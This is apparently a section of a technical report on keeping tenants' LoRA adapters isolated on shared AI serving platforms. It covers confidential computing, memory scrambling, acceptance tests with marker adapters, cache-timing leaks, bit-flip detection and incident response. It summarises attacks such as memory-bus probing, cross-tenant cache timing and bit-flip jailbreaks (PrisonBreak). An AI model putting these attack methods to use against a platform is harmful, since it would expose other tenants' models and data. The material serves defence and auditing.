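*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* applies these checks to a single adapter. The design aims to protect a client's private requests and an owner's private adapter from a cloud operator that neither trusts. The client and the owner separately verify that the hardware's signature is valid, that the platform's security status is acceptable, that the measurements match the approved application, and that the evidence belongs to the current connection. The owner then sends the adapter's decryption key, and the client sends its request.

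Inside the machine, the service decrypts the adapter and checks its configuration and all 392 matrices, including their shapes, rank and scaling. It loads the model from the same bytes in memory it just hashed. The fixed interface offers no way to replace the adapter, turn it off or set its scale to zero. Approval therefore covers the software, the model files and the way the service applies the adapter.

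The researchers tested each part on real TDX hardware:

- They booted one machine with a modified program that still reported its old name, and another with altered boot settings. Both failed attestation before receiving a key or a request.
- They replaced the base model's file just after the digest check. Loading from the checked bytes left all 180 answers unchanged, while reopening the file changed all 180. A read-only image prevented the replacement with either loading method.
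- They compared answers with the adapter on, off and set to zero scale. Turning it on changed all 144 answers, and the other two settings always agreed, so the adapter was really in use.

The protected service produced output identical to a direct run of the model on all 400 test dialogues. It took 0.94% longer, but both runs were inside TDX, so the difference reflects the overhead of the surrounding service, not of memory encryption. Setting up a connection, including attestation, took a median of 0.14 seconds.

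This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but only on a small scale, with a model of 0.6 billion weights running on a CPU. The cloud machine reported its platform status as out of date, which the strict policy rejected, so the researchers allowed it in their tests. A production service that did the same would accept known security gaps. The design also depends on the approved software being trustworthy and does not cover side channels, denial of service or attempts to copy the model by querying it.

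The study leaves sharing between several adapters to future work. Supporting it would mean authorising each request based on the adapter's identity and the client's permissions as well. Every owner would also have to approve the same engine and each update to it, which would be difficult with a thousand tenants. *Bilateral Protection* describes another option, LoRATEE, which keeps adapters in protected CPU memory and sends disguised values to an ordinary GPU for the base model's work. Its developers tested it with simulated protection hardware, so its real overhead is less certain.

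### Scrambling weights in GPU memory

CloakLM tries to make stolen memory useless without encrypting it. Jain and colleagues consider attackers who tap the connection between the processor and the GPU, or who copy GPU memory from another host or from a GPU on the same fabric. These attackers get raw bytes but no record of which layer each byte belongs to. The missing record is normally little obstacle, because serving software stores a model in long, orderly stretches.

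CloakLM loads a model's layers in random order, scatters their 2 MB memory pages across the card, and can move the pages again while the model is running. It also fills the connection's spare capacity with dummy traffic, which slows copying. The serving engine works as before because it keeps a map of the pages.

In tests on NVIDIA L40S cards, the researchers copied the memory and tried different page orders until the model gave a known answer. They rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without the defence, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it. Dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. The researchers only emulated the tap on the connection. In that test, which used a small image classifier, the defence reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing.

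The defence had no measurable effect on the speed of ordinary requests. The dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, and scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The added time is small, and the defence works on cards without confidential mode.

The protection is probably much weaker for adapters than for the whole models in these tests. A rank-16 matrix for a layer of width 4096 takes 131 KB, so a single 2 MB page can hold sixteen of them intact, and moving the page doesn't break them up. An attacker who has a public copy of the base model could also recognise and exclude its pages, leaving far fewer to search for the adapter. Jain and colleagues didn't test this attack, and they say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible. CloakLM also assumes a trustworthy host, so it doesn't protect a tenant from an operator who can read the page map.

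### Flaws in the protected software

Encrypted memory can also hide an intruder. Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealmEye* that a confidential machine still runs a full operating system and network services. An attacker who gets in through a software flaw can steal weights, alter answers and conceal the programs doing it. The hardware blocks the operator from inspecting the machine from outside, and an attestation report from boot time won't reveal the break-in either.

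RealmEye restores some of that visibility on Arm processors. It puts a monitor in the small layer of trusted software that manages Arm's confidential machines, where an intruder inside one of those machines can't reach it. The monitor reads the machine's memory and sends encrypted results to the owner. It can set its own scan times, so a dishonest operator can't warn the intruder to clean up first. On Arm's simulator, it detected a real rootkit that hid processes and redirected system calls.

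A platform using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs can't adopt this design unchanged, and a monitor that checks for kernel tampering wouldn't detect an engine selecting the wrong adapter. Putting less software in the protected machine is more practical. The TDX adapter service does this with a read-only file system, an unprivileged account and no interactive console. These limits make a break-in harder, but the platform still has to fix flaws quickly, and each fix produces a new measurement for tenants to approve.

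### Physical attacks on the hardware

NVIDIA's stated goals include protection against probes on the PCIe and DDR memory connections, but Nertney and Mandakolathur place "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. That exclusion looks more worrying since academic researchers published the TEE.fail attack in October 2025. They put a probe between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign Intel attestation reports. The attack relied on the processor always encrypting the same data at the same address to the same result. The encryption for messages to the GPU avoids this weakness by using a counter.

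A stolen signing key is worse than one stolen adapter because its holder can produce a valid attestation report for a machine with no protection. Tenants who trust the report will send that machine their keys, which puts even adapters that never ran on the probed server at risk.

Confidential computing is still useful against other tenants inside virtual machines and administrators who work only remotely, because neither can carry out this attack. It is much weaker against an operator who owns the building and is willing to tamper with the servers. A tenant can choose to accept attestation reports only from machines that a reputable cloud company confirms are in its data centres, but the tenant then has to trust the company again.

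### When to pay for it

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 AI and security experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the priorities listed. They were considering how to protect AI systems in general, not how to keep customers apart on one engine.

Encrypted memory with attestation is worth paying for when the provider rents its servers from a company that its tenants don't trust, or when a tenant's contract or regulator requires that the provider's own staff can't read its data. It also makes sense for tenants who run their own code on a whole supported GPU, because they have already accepted the main expense. For a small adapter on a shared engine, the money is better spent on the engine's own checks. Putting the shared engine in a confidential machine can still protect all its tenants from the host, but the provider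 shouldn't describe this as isolation between tenants.

Most of the earlier controls remain necessary. Stored adapters still need signatures, because attestation of the engine doesn't show which file is the insurer's current model. The platform also still needs its existing storage permissions, network rules and checks inside its shared training and serving programs. However, confidential mode takes over some of the clearing of a GPU between tenants.

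## Testing isolation and responding to contamination

A platform with every control described so far can still fail to keep its tenants apart if a single setting is wrong. SAP, for example, checked its customers' job configurations but missed two options. An acceptance test checks the running platform for such gaps before customers depend on it. The test below has four parts, which can be run in order by an operator, or by an auditor with test accounts, the platform's logs and a way to read GPU memory.

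The test machines should match production in engine version, driver, GPU model, cache settings and number of loaded adapters. Singh and colleagues' model of a test environment includes a record of residual risk, which covers conditions that the test didn't reproduce. On an AI platform, that record might list the cache shared between servers as untested, so that nobody later assumes a passed test covered it.

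Each part should begin with a deliberate fault. If the operator changes one bit of a test adapter and the digest check doesn't detect the change, the check is broken, and a later pass would not show that an adapter is unaltered.

### Comparing digests around a hostile job

The operator computes a digest of the base model and of every other tenant's adapter, runs a hostile job from a test account, and computes the digests again. Both rounds should cover the stored files and the copies in GPU memory, and the operator should keep the results where the job can't write. The job should try what a malicious customer would try:

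- write to another tenant's storage path, or choose an adapter name that leads there
- call internal services and try to load an adapter directly
- retry a finished job using its old slot number
- submit unusual ranks, huge losses and malformed files
- stop halfway through a load or a merge

Every digest must match. Real customers may publish new adapters during the test, so the operator should check any difference against the log of authorised updates before treating it as a failure.

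In fused training, the other tenants' adapters are training too, so they are expected to change. The operator can instead register a test tenant that submits no examples, and check that its adapter and optimiser state stay identical to the last bit however many steps the other tenants take. This check exposes an optimiser that updates every adapter whenever one tenant requests a step.

Digests can match even after a temporary change, such as a merge that the engine reversed before the second round. Taking another digest while the job runs makes such a change harder to miss. Digests also can't show whether the job read someone else's files, so the operator should search the access logs for that.

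### Marker adapters

An engine can hold the right weights and still apply them to the wrong request. To test for this, the operator trains two adapters to give different harmless answers to the same question. For example, when asked for the depot code, one test tenant's adapter replies "heron-4417" and the other's replies "maple-9032". Random codes are best because no other model is likely to produce them by chance. The adapters should have the same rank and change the same matrices, so that the engine could mix them up without raising an error.

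A script then sends the question for both tenants, mixed with ordinary traffic, and counts three kinds of reply: the right code, the other tenant's code, and neither. A reply with neither code can mean the engine skipped the adapter or used cached keys from a different adapter.

The conditions should be as difficult as the platform will ever face. The operator can:

- give the engine more adapters than fit in GPU memory, which forces constant swapping
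- restart servers while requests are waiting
- replace an adapter with a new version that has a new code but the same name
- put the same long text before the question for both tenants, so that a cache that ignores adapters would reuse the wrong keys

Marker adapters can also test joint training. The operator trains two of them in the same batches and then prompts each one for the other's code.

### How much a clean result proves

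Suppose the engine mixes up a fraction $p$ of requests, each independently of the others. The chance of seeing no mix-up in $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 clean requests, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1%, which still allows about 1,000 mistakes in a million requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean requests. At one request a second, that is about five weeks, so it makes sense to keep the marker test running after launch.

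The formula also assumes independent requests, but mix-ups tend to come in groups. If the engine puts an adapter in the wrong slot, every request for that adapter may fail until the next swap. A test with 3,000 requests but only 30 swaps is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, so the bound on the rate of faulty swaps is about 9.5%. The operator should count swaps and restarts as well as requests. Even 3,000 independent swaps would have only a 26% chance of revealing a bug that affects one swap in 10,000.

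These bounds apply only to the conditions tested. They matter only when testing finds no mix-ups, because a single confirmed mix-up means the platform has failed.

### Training beside a disruptive neighbour

A neighbour can distort training without passing on any text, for example by causing the program to shrink everyone's gradients. To detect this, the operator repeats a training job with the same data, settings and random seed, changing only the neighbour. The job runs alone, then beside a well-behaved neighbour, then beside one that multiplies its loss by 100, produces invalid numbers or cancels halfway through.

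Harmless neighbours can change the last digits of a job's weights, because batch size affects rounding. The fairest test therefore compares the job run beside a well-behaved neighbour with the same job run beside a disruptive one, where both neighbours send the same number of sequences of the same lengths. Running the job alone as well helps show whether merely having a neighbour matters.

For each run, the operator computes the product $BA$, which the adapter adds to the base model, then averages the products within each group and measures the distance between the two averages. A permutation test checks whether that distance is unusually large by comparing it with the distances from every other way of dividing the same runs into two equal groups. With three runs per group, there are only ten possible divisions, so even the clearest result would occur by chance 10% of the time. Four runs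 per group reduce this to 2.9%, and five to 0.8%. If the program adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, the weights should match exactly, and one pair of runs is enough.

Comparing the adapters' answers would be a much weaker test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one step of LoRA training changed a half-billion-weight model about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning. A neighbour's effect on an adapter can be even smaller.

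### Response times across accounts

The last part checks whether one account can detect what another has sent. The audit by Gu and colleagues suits this because it starts with the easiest case, in which one account sends a prompt up to 25 times and then checks whether repeating it is faster. The audit moves on to two accounts in the same organisation, and then to accounts in different organisations, only if this first step reveals caching. Without that step, finding no caching between organisations might only mean that the timing method doesn't work.

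Gu and colleagues reported caching only if chance alone would produce such a large difference in response times less than once in 100 million tests. This strict threshold protects providers from false accusations, but an operator looking for its own leaks should investigate much weaker evidence, such as a difference that chance would produce once in 100 tests.

If a supposedly new prompt is already in the cache, the two sets of times will look alike, which *Governing the KV Cache* warns is easy to mistake for a pass. The paper's measurements come from vLLM's internal counters, which exclude network delays. The test should run when the platform has little traffic and use long prompts, because a cache hit saves more time on them.

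Timing only the test prompt can miss a leak. When a cached prompt finishes early, every request queued behind it also finishes early. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that a hit on 1,024 cached tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner on an idle vLLM engine. Some proposed defences delay the cached reply so that it looks uncached, but Sun and Xiao still detected the hit almost every time by timing the requests behind it.

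The tester should therefore also send a few one-token requests straight after each test prompt and compare their times. If the times indicate a cache hit, the fix is to stop sharing the cache. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for every group of users who must not learn about each other, so one reseller's account may need several salts.

### Checks during operation

A platform that passes the acceptance test can still develop faults later. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Those bugs made answers worse but did not mix up tenants. If a fault affected 16% of requests and changed the answer to a test question whenever it occurred, 18 requests would have a better than 95% chance of revealing it.

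The most thorough check is to repeatedly hash the weights in GPU memory and compare the results with the expected digests. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes scanning billions of weights as too computationally demanding, but it is discussing small devices. A server can spread the work out by hashing a different 1% of the base model every minute, which covers all of it in 100 minutes. Adapters are small enough to hash whole. The platform should keep the expected digests outside the engine, so that someone who takes over the engine can't edit them.

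Reading memory-error counters adds almost no overhead, but the counters work only if error correction is on. Lin and colleagues note that Amazon's and Google's clouds let guest virtual machines turn it off, so the platform should check the setting whenever a machine starts.

In Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues' *LM-Fix* (2025), the server tests a model's weights by running a fixed probe prompt through the model and comparing the numbers from its last layer with a stored reference. This is much more sensitive than reading the text, because a small error can change those numbers without changing the chosen word. Checking the text for nonsense would not be enough to detect SilentStriker, which damages a model's accuracy while keeping its text fluent.

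Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped single random bits 500,000 times in each of ten models. A 200-token probe after every user request detected 91.1% to 99.8% of the flips, depending on the model, and slowed the server by 1% to 7.7%. A 1,000-token probe detected at least 96.8%, but slowed the server by 3.5% to 28.9%. Most of the missed flips were in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the model predicted text. The method also detected every PrisonBreak jailbreak they tried.

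This method needs some changes for a shared engine. The probe must bypass the prefix cache, because old cached keys could hide a change in the weights. The batch size must be fixed, because rounding differences would otherwise cause false alarms. Each adapter also needs its own reference, so checking 40 adapters with 200 tokens each means processing 8,000 tokens. Running these checks in one batch also tests whether the engine matches each request with the right adapter.

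| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest of weights in GPU memory | Any changed bit in the hashed weights | Changes reversed between checks, altered library code, wrong adapter selection | Memory traffic, which the operator should measure on its own engine |
| Memory-error counter | Flips that the hardware corrects or detects | Silent multi-bit flips, software errors | Almost nothing once error correction is on |
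| Fixed probe prompt | Most flips that matter, and some faults in caches or arithmetic | Some low-order bits, adapters without a probe | 1–7.7% with 200 tokens per request |

Checking every few minutes is safer than checking every several hours. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that checks can be less frequent because Rowhammer attacks take many hours, but an attacker can spend those hours looking for weak spots in its own memory before the insurer's weights arrive.

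None of these checks covers the KV cache properly. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes a checksum for each cached block, which the processor verifies before the GPU uses the block. This misses any bit flip that occurs between verification and use. The measured overhead is also a minimum, because the test machine's processor and GPU shared memory, while most servers would have to copy each block between them. vLLM's maintainers declined the patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. Clearing the cache regularly is a simpler precaution.

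### What a tenant can verify from outside

A tenant can't hash the provider's GPU memory, but it can test whether its answers still come from the same model. The simplest way is to include a few training examples that teach its adapter a secret code, then ask for the code every hour. If the answers no longer contain the code, the base model or another adapter may be producing them. Small changes to the weights would probably leave the code intact, so detecting them requires statistical tests on the answers.

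Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each of several possible next tokens. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and compared the average log probabilities from two periods. About 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

B3IT, a 2026 method, needs only a model's text output. It looks for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost tied, because even a small change in the weights can break the tie. It then samples five such prompts three times each. An evenly tied prompt gives the same token all three times in a quarter of cases, so all five do so by chance in only about one in a thousand checks.

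A provider might also send only some requests to a different model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, test for this by running the claimed model themselves and counting how many of the provider's answers it would be very unlikely to write. They first adjust for temperature, since honest providers set it differently.

| Method | What the tenant needs | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
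| Log-probability tracking | An API that returns log probabilities | 10 from each period | Score of 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect; $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| B3IT | Text replies only | 50 reference samples and 3 new ones for each of 5 prompts | Score of 0.9; $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights and a GPU | 200 replies | Caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases |

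The costs in the first two rows assume GPT-4.1's prices. API-TAIL wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. It performed worst when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. In one such case, it caught the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 replies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes an alternative that uses ordinary-looking prompts, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise the test and use the promised model to answer it. Mei and colleagues' version of this alternative never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests, but they were comparing it with their own competing method.

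Fine-tuned models are hard to test. Chauvin and colleagues found small LoRA changes difficult to detect with any method they tried, and API-TAIL's tests didn't include one adapter replacing another on the same base. A tenant also can't run API-TAIL on an adapter it can't download. For the insurer, the most practical combination is a secret marker and log-probability tracking. A replaced adapter should be easier to detect than a few extra training steps.

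These tests also can't identify the cause of a change. Over more than four months, the 2025 study found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, and each change could have come from new hardware, software or weights. In the 2026 study, one of eight lasting changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected one Mistral model to another. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats drift within one named model as a separate problem from substitution, and cites earlier work that found software-only tests don't reliably detect subtle substitutions. A positive result doesn't prove contamination, but it is a good reason to ask the provider for its digests and logs.

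### What standards and providers promise

General cloud-security standards require separation between customers but barely cover model weights. ISO/IEC 27017, from 2015, directs cloud providers to protect each customer's virtual environment from other customers. NIST's SP 800-53, revised in 2020, requires systems to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard, has stricter evidence requirements and makes shared hosting providers check the separation with penetration tests every six months. An auditor could check compliance with all three standards without examining how a serving engine chooses adapters.

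The Google Cloud and ModelScope statements covered earlier don't close this gap, and providers may not explain changes when asked. Chauvin and colleagues contacted four providers about suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they couldn't share details.

A tenant with valuable data should therefore have a contract that requires the provider to state which components the tenant shares with others, supply the digests of the base model and adapter in use, and give notice before changing either. The contract should also require recent results from the four tests, including the number of swaps, and set a deadline for reporting incidents.

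### Responding to contamination

The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident-response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities. A playbook is especially useful on a shared engine, because the obvious first reaction, restarting it, destroys evidence. A better order is:

1. Stop loading adapters on the affected engine and send its traffic elsewhere, but keep it running. GPU memory may hold the only copy of the altered weights.
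2. Preserve the weights, adapter tables, cached keys, error counters and logs. The copy will contain many tenants' data, so the platform should encrypt it and restrict access.
3. List every tenant that has shared the device, engine, training program or storage path since the last clean check. With hourly checks, this may mean one hour's tenants. If the platform checks only when it loads weights, it could mean several weeks' worth.
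4. Restore the base model and adapters from verified files, and clear the caches.
5. Repeat the acceptance test, with a new case that reproduces the fault.
6. Notify the affected tenants.

The right repair depends on where the weights or answers first went wrong.

| Finding | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The stored file fails its digest check | Someone replaced or damaged it | Restore a verified version and replace the credentials that allowed the change |
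| The file is correct but the GPU copy differs | A bit flip, faulty merge or hostile write | Reload the weights and take the card out of service until the cause is clear |
| Both are correct but the wrong marker appears | The engine chose the wrong adapter or cached keys | Correct the engine's tables or cache keys |
| All digests match but the training was faulty | Contamination before the program signed the adapter | Retrain from verified data |

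Retraining takes longest because no clean copy of the adapter exists. LM-Fix can repair up to 50 damaged weights per layer in place, more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. In-place repair suits a device with a slow connection. A server with verified files nearby should reload the model, because in-place repair could overwrite evidence and leave other damage undiscovered.

In its notice, the platform should tell each tenant what changed, when the change began and which of that tenant's requests the fault may have affected. The insurer can then review claims that the altered model sorted. If the incident exposed personal data covered by the EU's GDPR, the platform must tell the insurer without undue delay, and the insurer generally has 72 hours to inform its regulator.

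Tenants whose digests still match may need a notice too. An attacker who could read the engine's memory may have copied their adapters without changing them, and restoring files can't undo the copying.
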